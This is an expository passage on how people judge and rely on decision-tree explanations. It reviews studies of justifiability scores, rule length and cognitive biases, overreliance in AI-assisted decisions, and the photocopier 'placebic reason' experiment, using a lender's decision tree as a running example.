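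Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why programs learn conditions that point the wrong way. Near the leaves of a tree, or at the end of a long rule, few cases remain, so a useless condition can look informative by chance. Several conditions may also fit the data about equally well, and the program picks one regardless of whether it makes sense. In both situations, using an expert's expectations can improve the explanation with little or no loss of accuracy. The asthma pattern, by contrast, was real and would have appeared in any amount of data from the same hospitals.

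Accuracy also does not reliably show when an explanation counts a factor as evidence for the wrong conclusion. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every expectation, so that old age could only count as a sign of good health, accuracy fell to 88.1 percent, still higher than the 86.7 percent a standard decision-tree program achieved on the same data.

### A score for justifiability

If experts write down their expectations, a program can check a tree against them. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, introduced a measure of justifiability for this purpose and applied it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it as essentially a weighted sum, which we can write as

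J = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where p is the share of cases in which the model needs a feature to tell the classes apart, and w is the weight of that feature.

The lender's example has eight possible applicants, who differ in income, home ownership and missed payments. For a given feature, let p be the share of applicants whose result would change if only that feature changed. Let w be 1 if every such change goes in the expected direction and 0 otherwise.

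| Feature | Lender's tree: p | Lender's tree: w | Swapped tree: p | Swapped tree: w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 6/8 | 1 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Income | 2/8 | 1 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Home ownership | 2/8 | 1 | 2/8 | 1 |

The lender's tree gets 10/8, the highest score it could get with these shares. The swapped tree gets 2/8, or 14 percent of its maximum of 14/8. Income also loses its weight because, among applicants who have missed a payment and do not own a home, the swapped tree accepts those with low incomes and rejects those with high incomes. Someone reading only the paths for low incomes would miss this.

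A score like this is quick to compute and treats every tree alike, but it only checks expectations that somebody has written down. Nobody in the pneumonia project had listed asthma in advance. The researchers noticed the problem because they read the rule and found it strange. A survey can also bring out objections unrelated to direction, such as that a feature is unfair or that clerks record it carelessly.

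### Are short rules more convincing?

Learning programs are usually designed to favour small models, partly because their designers believe that people prefer them. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this belief on if-then rules, which have the same form as the path through a tree. They used 158 pairs of rules on four topics. Each pair normally had a short rule and a long one that were about equally accurate and applied to about the same number of cases. In one example, the short rule is that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a foul smell. The long rule is that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The short rule applies to 2,160 mushrooms in the data and the long one to 2,192, and all of them are poisonous.

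The researchers recruited people online in the United States, Britain and Canada and paid them seven cents per judgement. They chose topics that people could understand but could not judge reliably without looking things up, so participants had to rely on common sense. For each pair of rules, participants read a definition of "plausible" and chose one of five answers, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. To screen out careless answers, the researchers included test pairs in which both rules had the same conditions in a different order, so nobody should have preferred either.

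They measured the relationship between length and preference with Kendall's τ. Take any two judgements, and call them concordant if the one with the larger difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule, and discordant if it shows the weaker preference. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs of judgements. A τ of 1 means that preference always rises with length, and 0 means that there is no such tendency.

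| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People did not prefer short rules on any subject, and they preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. A τ of 0.37 means that, without ties, about 68 percent of the pairs of judgements would be concordant and the rest discordant.

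The project collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people over five experiments, but only 1,002 of them come from this experiment. The largest effect, for mushrooms, has the thinnest evidence, because all 250 judgements concern the same ten pairs of rules. The p-value was calculated as if each judgement were a separate piece of evidence, so one or two pairs with an unusually convincing long rule could have strongly influenced the result. Fürnkranz and colleagues say that their findings need to be repeated on other subjects and with experts.

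Earlier research has found both advantages and disadvantages in longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that medical experts in a 1993 study rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. Students in Allahyari and Lavesson's survey found larger models more understandable for data about labour, a subject they were expected to know, but less understandable for data about contact lenses. Additional conditions may help readers who can relate them to what they know and burden those who cannot.

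Longer rules may also seem more convincing because they describe a thing more fully than is needed to recognise it. A trunk is enough to recognise an animal as an elephant, but adding its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a better idea of what elephants are like. Similarly, the minimal sufficient reason for accepting the applicant at leaf D is that she has no missed payments, but she might find her full path more convincing because it resembles a description of a good borrower. Shortening paths to minimal sufficient reasons could therefore make them less plausible, even though the removed conditions had no effect on the decision.

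### How people misread rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran their other experiments to find out why people might prefer longer rules. They started with the *conjunction fallacy*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85 percent of people chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and in general P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A).

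Some people may make this mistake because they misunderstand "and". One film rule predicts a bad rating for films that belong to the groups "English-language films" and "films released in 2010". Only 55 films in the data belong to both groups. But "she invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group. Someone who reads the rule that way will think it covers all 995 English-language films and the other films from 2010.

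To test this, the researchers gave new participants extra quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true at once. To pass, participants had to prefer the other rule. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, where τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03, but only weakened for mushrooms, where τ fell from 0.37 to 0.28. Many more participants also failed the quiz and were removed, rising from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms. Those who passed may have been more careful in general, so their understanding of "and" may not fully explain the change. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that people might prefer trees to rules because the branches show what "and" means, but they did not test this.

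Preferring a longer rule is not necessarily a fallacy. Adding a condition cannot make a rule apply to more cases, but it can make the rule right more often. In the lender's example, "reject applicants with a missed payment" gives the wrong result for homeowners with high incomes, while "reject applicants who have a missed payment and do not own a home" always agrees with the lender's decision. The rules in each pair were about equally accurate, but participants in the first experiment did not know this. They could sensibly have guessed that the more specific rule was more accurate.

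In the third experiment, participants were shown how many films each rule applied to and what percentage it classified correctly. They now tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect (τ = −0.08). This fits *insensitivity to sample size*, the tendency to ignore how much evidence an estimate rests on. The rule about English-language films from 2010 is right for 29 of 55 films, or 53 percent, while the shorter rule about all English-language films is right for 518 of 995, or 52 percent. The standard error is about 6.7 percentage points for the first and 1.6 for the second, so the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. A leaf labelled "all 3 past borrowers repaid" could mislead a loan officer in the same way.

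For the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant each condition was. People preferred the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating for cities (τ = 0.31), films (0.22) and mushrooms (0.11), but not for traffic deaths (0.01). For mushrooms, rules with a higher *average* relevance were less popular (−0.19). One convincing condition can apparently make up for several weak ones. This might also explain part of the preference for length, since a longer rule has more chances to include a convincing condition. In a survey about the lender's tree, people might accept any rejection that mentions a missed payment without thinking about the other conditions, so researchers should ask about each one separately.

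The last experiment was on the *recognition heuristic*, the assumption that something familiar ranks higher than something unfamiliar. People often guess that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. Similarly, someone might accept the rule that host cities of the Summer Olympics have a high quality of living just because the Olympics are familiar. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated familiarity from the links between Wikipedia articles and found no significant correlation with preference on any of the three subjects they could test. They did not ask participants what they recognised, so the heuristic may still matter.

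People also seem to trust a rule more when its conditions belong together. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe earlier work in which people were more likely to accept a rule about cities that are European capitals of culture and home to many book publishers than one that combined capitals of culture with the founding of airlines. Yet rules that differ in coherence can divide the cases similarly. In data on unemployment in France, different combinations of latitude, longitude, area and population all separated mainland departments from overseas ones in much the same way. The researchers could make a learning program choose the more coherent combination without a significant loss of accuracy. A lender could likewise choose the most agreeable tree from many that fit its records equally well, so a better rating would not mean that the policy had improved.

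### When the prediction surprises the reader

People's opinions of an explanation can also depend on whether they expected the prediction. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions* with two trees, one predicting whether a childcare centre would accept a child and the other whether customers would leave a telephone company. The analysis covers 83 people, 41 for childcare and 42 for the telephone company. Participants read about a case, saw some statistics and guessed the outcome, then saw the tree's prediction with two explanations side by side.

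One explanation gave only the path. The other added a sentence about why the prediction might be surprising. For example, children who already have good childcare are usually more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54 versus 11 percent), but if their health is average and their parents' employment is challenging, they are almost certain to get priority. Participants rated both explanations from 1 to 5.

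| | Expected prediction: path only | Expected prediction: path with added sentence | Unexpected prediction: path only | Unexpected prediction: path with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare: helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 3.20 | 3.61 | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Childcare: makes me willing to act | 3.41 | 3.64 | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Telephone: helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.62 |
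| Telephone: makes me willing to act | 3.17 | 3.14 | 2.83 | 3.25 |

For childcare, people rated the path about half a point lower on both statements when the prediction differed from their guess, although a path describes the tree's decision equally well whether or not the reader expected it. The researchers tested the differences between the two explanations but not those between expected and unexpected predictions, and the surprising cases may have been harder to follow. Still, the pattern suggests that people partly rate an explanation by whether they agree with the result.

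The added sentence helped most when people were surprised, raising understanding by 0.95 points for unexpected childcare predictions and by 0.41 for expected ones. It also lengthened the explanations from 29 words to 60 on average. Length cannot be the only reason people liked the sentence, because they did not prefer every kind of longer explanation. In the telephone survey, when the prediction was expected and the sentence only pointed out that a feature had less influence than it seemed, people chose the plain path 20 times and the longer explanation 14 times.

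In a second experiment, 89 people imagined being patients with a high or low predicted risk of heart disease. The researchers gave them a goal of understanding, changing or keeping the prediction, and let them choose follow-up questions. Whatever the goal, they most often asked what would lead to a different prediction. The researchers paired each goal with only one patient, so some of the differences between goals may be due to differences between patients.

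Maruf and colleagues wanted this tree to give credible results, so before the experiment they removed two nodes that seemed unintuitive and were very inaccurate for the rarer outcome. This was sensible for a study of explanations, but it means the researchers had already judged what was reasonable before the participants did. The participants' ratings therefore cannot show how people would have reacted to the program's original tree.

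### Evidence about the model or about the judge

The asthma rule is a good reason to ask experts, since no calculation on the hospital data would have produced their objection. But people tend to approve of explanations that match what they already believe. Schuff and colleagues suspected that people in their 2026 experiment had mistaken their own opinions about restaurant reviews for knowledge of the system, and someone judging a lender's tree could make the same mistake.

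The two neurologists' average ratings for the rules learned without expected directions were 3.25 and 0.25. They had read the same rules, so the three-point gap arose because one neurologist was far harder to please. Both averages rose by just over two points when the directions were right, which is evidence about the rules themselves. An average from only one expert would not have separated the expert's strictness from the quality of the rules.

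An expert's objection to a path in a decision tree is evidence of a fault only to the extent that the expert is more likely to object to faulty paths than to sound ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 paths in a lender's tree are faulty. Experts who object to 80 percent of the faulty paths and 20 percent of the sound ones will object to 8 faulty paths and 18 sound ones. Their objection raises the chance that a path is faulty from 10 percent to 31 percent (8 out of 26). Experts who dislike automated lending and object to 80 percent of all paths will object to 8 faulty paths and 72 sound ones. The chance stays at 10 percent, so their objections reflect only their attitude. A researcher can estimate these rates by mixing the original paths with deliberately faulty ones, made for instance by swapping the predictions at two leaves.

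If a lender trains a decision tree on its loan officers' past decisions, the officers will probably find the tree reasonable because it imitates them. Their approval would then be no evidence that the decisions were good. If the officers had unfairly favoured homeowners, they might see nothing wrong with a tree that does the same. Judgements from people who had no part in those decisions, or who know which borrowers later repaid, would be more informative.

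Experts can also be wrong when they object, and a surprising branch is sometimes a discovery. Pazzani and colleagues allow that violations of expectations might lead to new insights if researchers try to explain them. It therefore helps to ask experts for their reasons as well as a rating, because a low rating alone doesn't give researchers a claim to check. The doctors explained their distrust of the asthma rule with a claim about where hospitals sent these patients, which anyone with the admission records could check.

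## Experiments on trust and on spotting a model's mistakes

The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had time to consider it on its own. A loan officer using a decision tree sees one applicant after another and must decide each time whether to follow the tree or overrule it. Good explanations should lead her to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers show people a model's predictions, some of them wrong, and record which ones they follow.

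### Clear models and overpriced apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression rather than a tree. Its simpler version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula next to each prediction, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers also made a version with eight features, shown with or without its formula. The versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

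The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Participants first practised on ten apartments and then saw the real prices. For each of 12 new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it and u the participant's own estimate, then |m − g| measures how badly the participant simulated the model, and |m − u| measures how far the participant deviated from it.

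People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at simulating the model, but they did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, they deviated from its predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The two-feature group also rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale. Someone with only these ratings would have expected them to follow the model more closely.

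With the last apartment, the researchers tested whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. The apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,516,000. That is far too high, because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom even if there is only one bedroom. People who saw the formula could have spotted this fault, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who did not see it, which is the opposite of the expected effect. The difference was statistically significant but small. The published variance figures imply a gap of about $37,000, or 2.4 percent of the model's price. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, the gap was about 4.5 percent.

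Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, since people busy with a formula may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. Participants had just written down their guess at the model's prediction, and those who knew the formula had guessed high.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw any model and revised their estimates afterwards. This time, seeing the formula made people neither worse nor better at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction, as a share of its distance from their first estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the two-feature model, whose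 formula they could see, as with the eight-feature model, whose formula was hidden.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people estimated prices without first guessing the model's output, and half of them got a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those without a warning, again, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the bad predictions. They could not have been anchored by a guess they never made, so overload seems the likelier cause. The warning made people correct the model more, and among those who got it, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

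The researchers acknowledge that decision trees could give different results. A path is usually shorter than a formula with eight weights, so it may cause less overload. But it directs attention to the features the tree tests, so a loan officer who reads "high income, owns a home" might approve the applicant without noticing a recent bankruptcy elsewhere in the file.

### A decision tree at the end of a neural network

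Wan and colleagues took their definition of interpretability from the apartment experiments. A model is interpretable under this definition if a person can check its predictions and tell when it has made a sizable mistake. They tested it on neural-backed decision trees, which replace the last layer of an image-recognition network.

In an ordinary network, the last layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "ship". It multiplies the numbers that the earlier layers produce for a picture by each class's weights, adds up the results and chooses the class with the highest total. Wan and colleagues turn each class's list of weights into a leaf. A clustering program then joins the most similar leaves under a shared node and keeps joining similar groups until a single node at the top connects them all. Each node's weights are the average of those of all the leaves below it.

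To classify a picture, the tree compares it with the weights of each branch at a node and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path:

p(leaf) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a small tree first separates animals from vehicles. For one picture, the top node gives "animal" 55 percent and "vehicle" 45 percent. The animal node gives "cat" and "dog" about equal probability, while the vehicle node gives "car" 90 percent and "ship" 10 percent.

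| Leaf | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 × 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Dog | 0.55 × 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Car | 0.45 × 0.90 | 0.405 |
| Ship | 0.45 × 0.10 | 0.045 |

The tree outputs "car", although its top node gave "animal" a higher probability. The method can therefore recover from a doubtful early decision. With one network and a data set of 200 classes, it classified 67.7 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 64.4 percent when the tree took the more likely branch at every node.

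The multiplication also changes what a path explains. In the lender's tree, the leaf an applicant reaches depends only on her answers to the questions on that path. Here, the tree chose "car" because its product was higher than every other leaf's. The path "vehicle, car" alone does not show that the top node favored the other branch, or that "car" came out highest partly because the tree gave cat and dog similar probabilities.

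Wan and colleagues then train the network further, with a penalty when the tree gives the right class a low probability. On CIFAR10, a data set of small pictures in ten classes, the tree was right 94.8 percent of the time and the original network 95.0 percent. The surveys used CIFAR10 and this type of network.

The clustering program groups classes without naming the groups. Each node's name is the most specific WordNet term that covers every class below it. Wan and colleagues call these names hypotheses about what a node responds to, and point out that a bird can look more like a plane than like a cat because birds and planes both appear against the sky. WordNet also lacks suitable terms for many visual groupings, such as things found in water.

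The researchers tested some of the node names with pictures of things the network had not trained on. If a node separates animals from vehicles, for example, it should send a turtle to the animal branch. With the type of network used in the surveys, that node sent 74.8 percent of such pictures to the expected branch. The figure was 54.9 percent for a node labelled "placental" versus "vertebrate", a name that makes little sense because placental mammals are vertebrates. In a separate test, a tree put 88 percent of seashore pictures in a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, although the pictures contained no vehicles. The name "vehicle" describes fairly accurately where pictures of the ten training classes end up, but it can be a poor explanation of why.

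### Finding the misclassified picture

Each respondent in the first survey saw explanations for three pictures and had to say which picture the model had misclassified. The researchers hid the model's final answer. Those given tree explanations saw the earlier steps with their probabilities, such as "Animal (90%)" followed by "Mammal (95%)". The others saw class probabilities and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the network's output.

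| | Correct answers out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tree explanations | 237 | 39.5% |
| Saliency maps | 87 | 14.5% |
| Guessing one of three | 200 | 33.3% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that people recognised mistakes nearly three times better with the tree than with saliency maps. If respondents had to choose one of the three pictures, those with the tree did only about 1.2 times as well as guessing, and those with saliency maps did far worse than guessing. Guessing would have given about 200 right answers, so something must have steered the saliency-map group towards the wrong pictures. If respondents could decline to choose, 200 is the wrong comparison for both groups. In either case, the threefold difference is due in large part to how badly people did with saliency maps.

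Hiding the tree's final answer made the task harder, because about 37 percent of the tree's errors happen at its last decision. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, for example, the visible steps "animal" and "mammal" are both correct and don't reveal the error. If the survey had the same share of such errors, they would account for 222 of the 600 answers. Guessing would get 74 of these right. That leaves 163 correct answers out of the other 378, or 43 percent, so by this estimate people still missed more than half of the errors they had a chance to see.

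This survey may not tell us much about ordinary decision trees. A person can look at a picture of a plane, read "animal" and know that the tree is wrong. But the steps in a path through a lender's tree are facts from the application, such as "owns a home". These are normally true even when the prediction is wrong, so checking them will not expose the mistake. To spot it, the loan officer needs to know something the tree left out or have a reason to doubt the rule.

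### Following the tree on blurred pictures

In the second survey, the researchers blurred the pictures so heavily that people classified only 163 of 600 correctly (27.2 percent). They then showed people blurred pictures, each with two different predictions, one from the original network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its path. The tree was right in 30 percent of cases, the network in another 30 percent, and both were wrong in the remaining 40 percent.

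With this help, people got 255 of 600 right (42.5 percent). They agreed with the tree 312 times (52 percent), with the network 167 times (28 percent) and with neither 119 times. Wan and colleagues count the preference for the tree as an improvement in trust. But the tree was right no more often than the network, and people agreed with it far more often than it was right.

Much of this agreement was overreliance. If each case got an equal number of answers, the tree was right for 180 of the 600. Even if people followed it every time it was right, they also followed it at least 132 times when it was wrong. Across the two models, people agreed with a prediction 479 times. Anyone who agreed with a correct prediction gave a correct answer, and only 255 answers were correct, so at least 224 of the agreements were with wrong predictions.

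People did have some ability to tell good predictions from bad ones, however. If they had followed the tree 52 percent of the time and the network 28 percent of the time, regardless of which was right, they would have got about 94 answers right from the tree and 50 from the network. Choosing their own answer when both models were wrong could have added at most 48, for a total of about 192. They actually got 255 right. Their ability may have come from the paths, the saliency maps or the blurred pictures, and a group that saw both predictions without explanations would have helped to separate these possibilities.

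Overreliance was also fairly reasonable here, because someone who is right 27 percent of the time alone loses little by adopting a prediction that is right 30 percent of the time. Overreliance by a loan officer with useful information of her own would do more harm.

Researchers can report such errors in two ways. Overreliance is usually the share of wrong predictions that people follow, which for the tree was at least 132 out of 420, or 31 percent. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which for the tree was at least 132 out of 312, or 42 percent. A person who accepts every answer has an overreliance of 100 percent with any model that makes mistakes, but their false trust equals the model's error rate, which is 70 percent for this tree and would be 5 percent for a model that is right 95 percent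 of the time. False trust can therefore be low because the model is good, even if its users never check its answers.

The false-trust experiment used explanations written by language models. False trust was very high when an explanation included only arguments for the answer, and lowest when it included arguments for and against. A path through a decision tree also gives only reasons for the prediction. Where a tree predicts default, a lender could add to the explanation, for example, that 20 of the 50 past borrowers at that leaf repaid, and then test whether loan officers catch more of the tree's mistakes.

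### Choosing an expert to trust

The third survey asked people directly whom they trusted. They saw a picture with two "experts", one explained by a saliency map and one by a tree, and could choose either or neither. The researchers used only pictures for which both models gave the same prediction. Of the 374 respondents who chose an expert, 65.9 percent chose the tree. The figure was 73.5 percent when the prediction was wrong.

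Both experts were wrong in those cases, so the best answer was "neither", but the percentages leave out everyone who gave that answer. The 73.5 percent would look the same whether many people or hardly anyone rejected both experts when the prediction was wrong. A more useful result would be the share of *all* respondents who chose "neither", reported separately for right and wrong predictions.

The result is further evidence, as Wan and colleagues say, that people trust the trees more. But trust is warranted only if it depends on whether the model is trustworthy, and here the preference for the tree was at least as strong when the tree was wrong. One possible reason is that most of a wrong path can be correct. For example, if the image shows a cat, only the last step of "animal, mammal, dog" is wrong.

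### When a simplified task gives the opposite answer

In most of the experiments on how well people can use a tree, participants worked out the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such tasks predict what happens when people make their own decisions.

Participants saw 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real decision, others saw the AI's answer and judged the fat content themselves. Sixty-five of them also received explanations, which were similar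 plates half of the time and ingredient lists the other half.

| | Simplified task: examples | Simplified task: ingredients | Real decision: examples | Real decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | – | – | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

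In the simplified task, people preferred and trusted the examples more, but predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation. In the real decision, they preferred and trusted the ingredients more, but corrected the AI's mistakes more often with the examples. A researcher who relied on the simplified task would have missed the difference in error correction, and one who relied on trust ratings from the real decision would have chosen the explanation that led to more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

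They suspect the reason is mental effort. People cannot predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but they can make their own decision without reading it. Participants in the simplified task found the ingredients more demanding, so people making real decisions may have skipped the work and accepted the AI's answer. In a third study, 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as in the simplified task. Talking may have made them pay attention, though 11 people are too few to be sure. The two main tasks also differed in that only participants in the simplified task knew the true fat content.

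The explanation that is better at exposing mistakes does not always lead to more correct decisions. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the share of correct decisions is

C = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where r is how often people are correct when the AI is right and w is how often they are correct when it is wrong. With a at 0.75, the examples give 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74.3 percent and the ingredients give 72.8 percent. For an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the same behaviour would give 77.3 and 79.4 percent, so the ingredients would come out ahead. (The gap between 78 and 81 percent was not statistically significant, so this only illustrates the trade-off.) A lender also has to consider what each mistake costs, since a loan that is never repaid may cost far more than a good customer turned away.

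Neither explanation was a decision tree, although the list of ingredients is closer to a path through a tree because it gives features that support the answer. The experiment is still a reason for caution about trees, because high scores for following a tree come from people whose task was to follow it, while a busy loan officer may read only the word "reject".

### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

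Recent experiments on trees rarely test reliance directly. In *ReShap*, participants rated their trust in the Ms. Pac-Man tree but did not have to accept good moves or reject bad ones. The same paper shows why matching another model is a poor basis for trust. In a spacecraft-landing game, one tree chose the same action as the network it imitated in 78 percent of situations, and a logistic regression did so in 73 percent. Yet the tree earned only 45.6 percent of the network's score, while the logistic regression earned 198.4 percent. The match rate counts every move equally, though some moves evidently matter much more than others.

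In its review of earlier research, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations were persuasive and often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones. This is relevant to decision trees because a path through a tree has the same form as a rule.

The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. It measures each effect as the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation. People given an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given only the predictions by just 0.09. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 0.09 difference means that a randomly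 chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person with only the predictions about 52.5 percent of the time.

Even that small benefit may be overestimated. In comparisons with AI that gave no explanation, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.05 (not statistically significant) in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant differences between explanations that score features, show similar examples or describe changes that would reverse the prediction. Trees were not a separate category, and most of the studies added explanations to a model after training, so the average effect could be different for trees that make the decisions themselves. An average close to zero can also result from a benefit when the AI is right and a similar harm when it is wrong.

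In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations changed people's confidence more than their decisions. Participants answered alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 49.8 percent after the prediction and 48.8 percent after the explanation, while confidence rose significantly. The AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, so participants would probably have done much better by copying it. The explanation may have had little effect on their decisions because they had already seen the prediction and answered twice.

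### Who follows wrong advice, and what might help

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, so the study could measure whether the advice changed their minds. When the two differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. The gap shows that they had some ability to judge the advice. People with previous experience of AI switched to wrong answers less often than people without it (32.3 versus 40.2 percent).

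Knowledge of the subject may help too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, the tutors were also wrong 66.0 percent of the time and the online participants 75.5 percent. When it gave only written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly. On the questions the AI got wrong, both groups made more mistakes with its suggestions than without them. Results from online participants may therefore exaggerate how often a loan officer would follow a bad recommendation, but expertise would not necessarily prevent her from following one.

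People can also learn when to rely on a model if they find out how its predictions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. It argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because researchers have paid too little attention to human learning. Feedback on predictions is hard for lenders to get, since they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether a rejected applicant would have.

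Another approach is to make explanations more worthwhile to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people make fewer mistakes from overreliance when engaging with an explanation takes less effort or brings more benefit. This fits with what Buçinca and colleagues suspect, that people ignore explanations that take too much effort. A short path is easy to check against an application, which should be an advantage for decision trees. But the check mainly confirms that the tree applied its questions correctly. To decide whether the prediction is right for this applicant, the loan officer still has to consider information the questions don't cover.

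People might spot a model's mistakes more reliably if they made their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The third apartment experiment, in which the formula no longer hampered people, is consistent with this. The drawback is that people can become attached to their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42 percent, which would lower an even chance of switching to about 37 percent. This reluctance to switch protects people when the tree is wrong but also makes them more likely to reject its correct recommendations.

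## Experiments with empty, misleading and incomplete explanations

Researchers can test a survey by keeping the model's predictions the same and changing only the explanation. They give some participants a sound explanation and others one with a deliberate defect, then ask both groups the same questions. If people rate the defective explanation as highly as the sound one, the rating does not measure whatever the defect removed. Lower ratings for the defective explanation would show only that people noticed this defect, and they might still miss a subtler one. Equal ratings can also mislead, because a small experiment often fails to find a difference that exists. To show that two ratings are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose a margin, such as half a point on a seven-point scale, and check whether the data rule out any larger difference.

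### Reasons with no content

The empty explanation comes from a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people in a university library to let him or her use the machine first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard one with no content ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers called the empty reason "placebic". They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

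| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content unless agreeing would take some effort.

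The evidence for this famous result is thin. The whole effect of the empty reason is the difference between 9 and 14 people. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, and that the contrast between small and large favours, also 33 points, has a standard error of 19. He also notes that copier experiments by Folkes in 1985 did not reproduce the result, although Folkes used different reasons. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular version, in which the word "because" is enough. A loan matters more to most people than a place in a queue, so even the original result is weak evidence that rejected applicants would accept an empty reason.

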